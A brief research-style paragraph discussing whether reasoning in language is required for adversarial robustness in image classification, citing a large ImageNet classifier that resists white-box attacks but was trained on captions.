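Reasoning in words while classifying an image is easier to rule out as a requirement for robustness. The billion-parameter ImageNet classifier labels most images correctly under white-box attacks at the usual perturbation limit, without writing or checking a description. But it learned from captions, so robustness might still require training on language.
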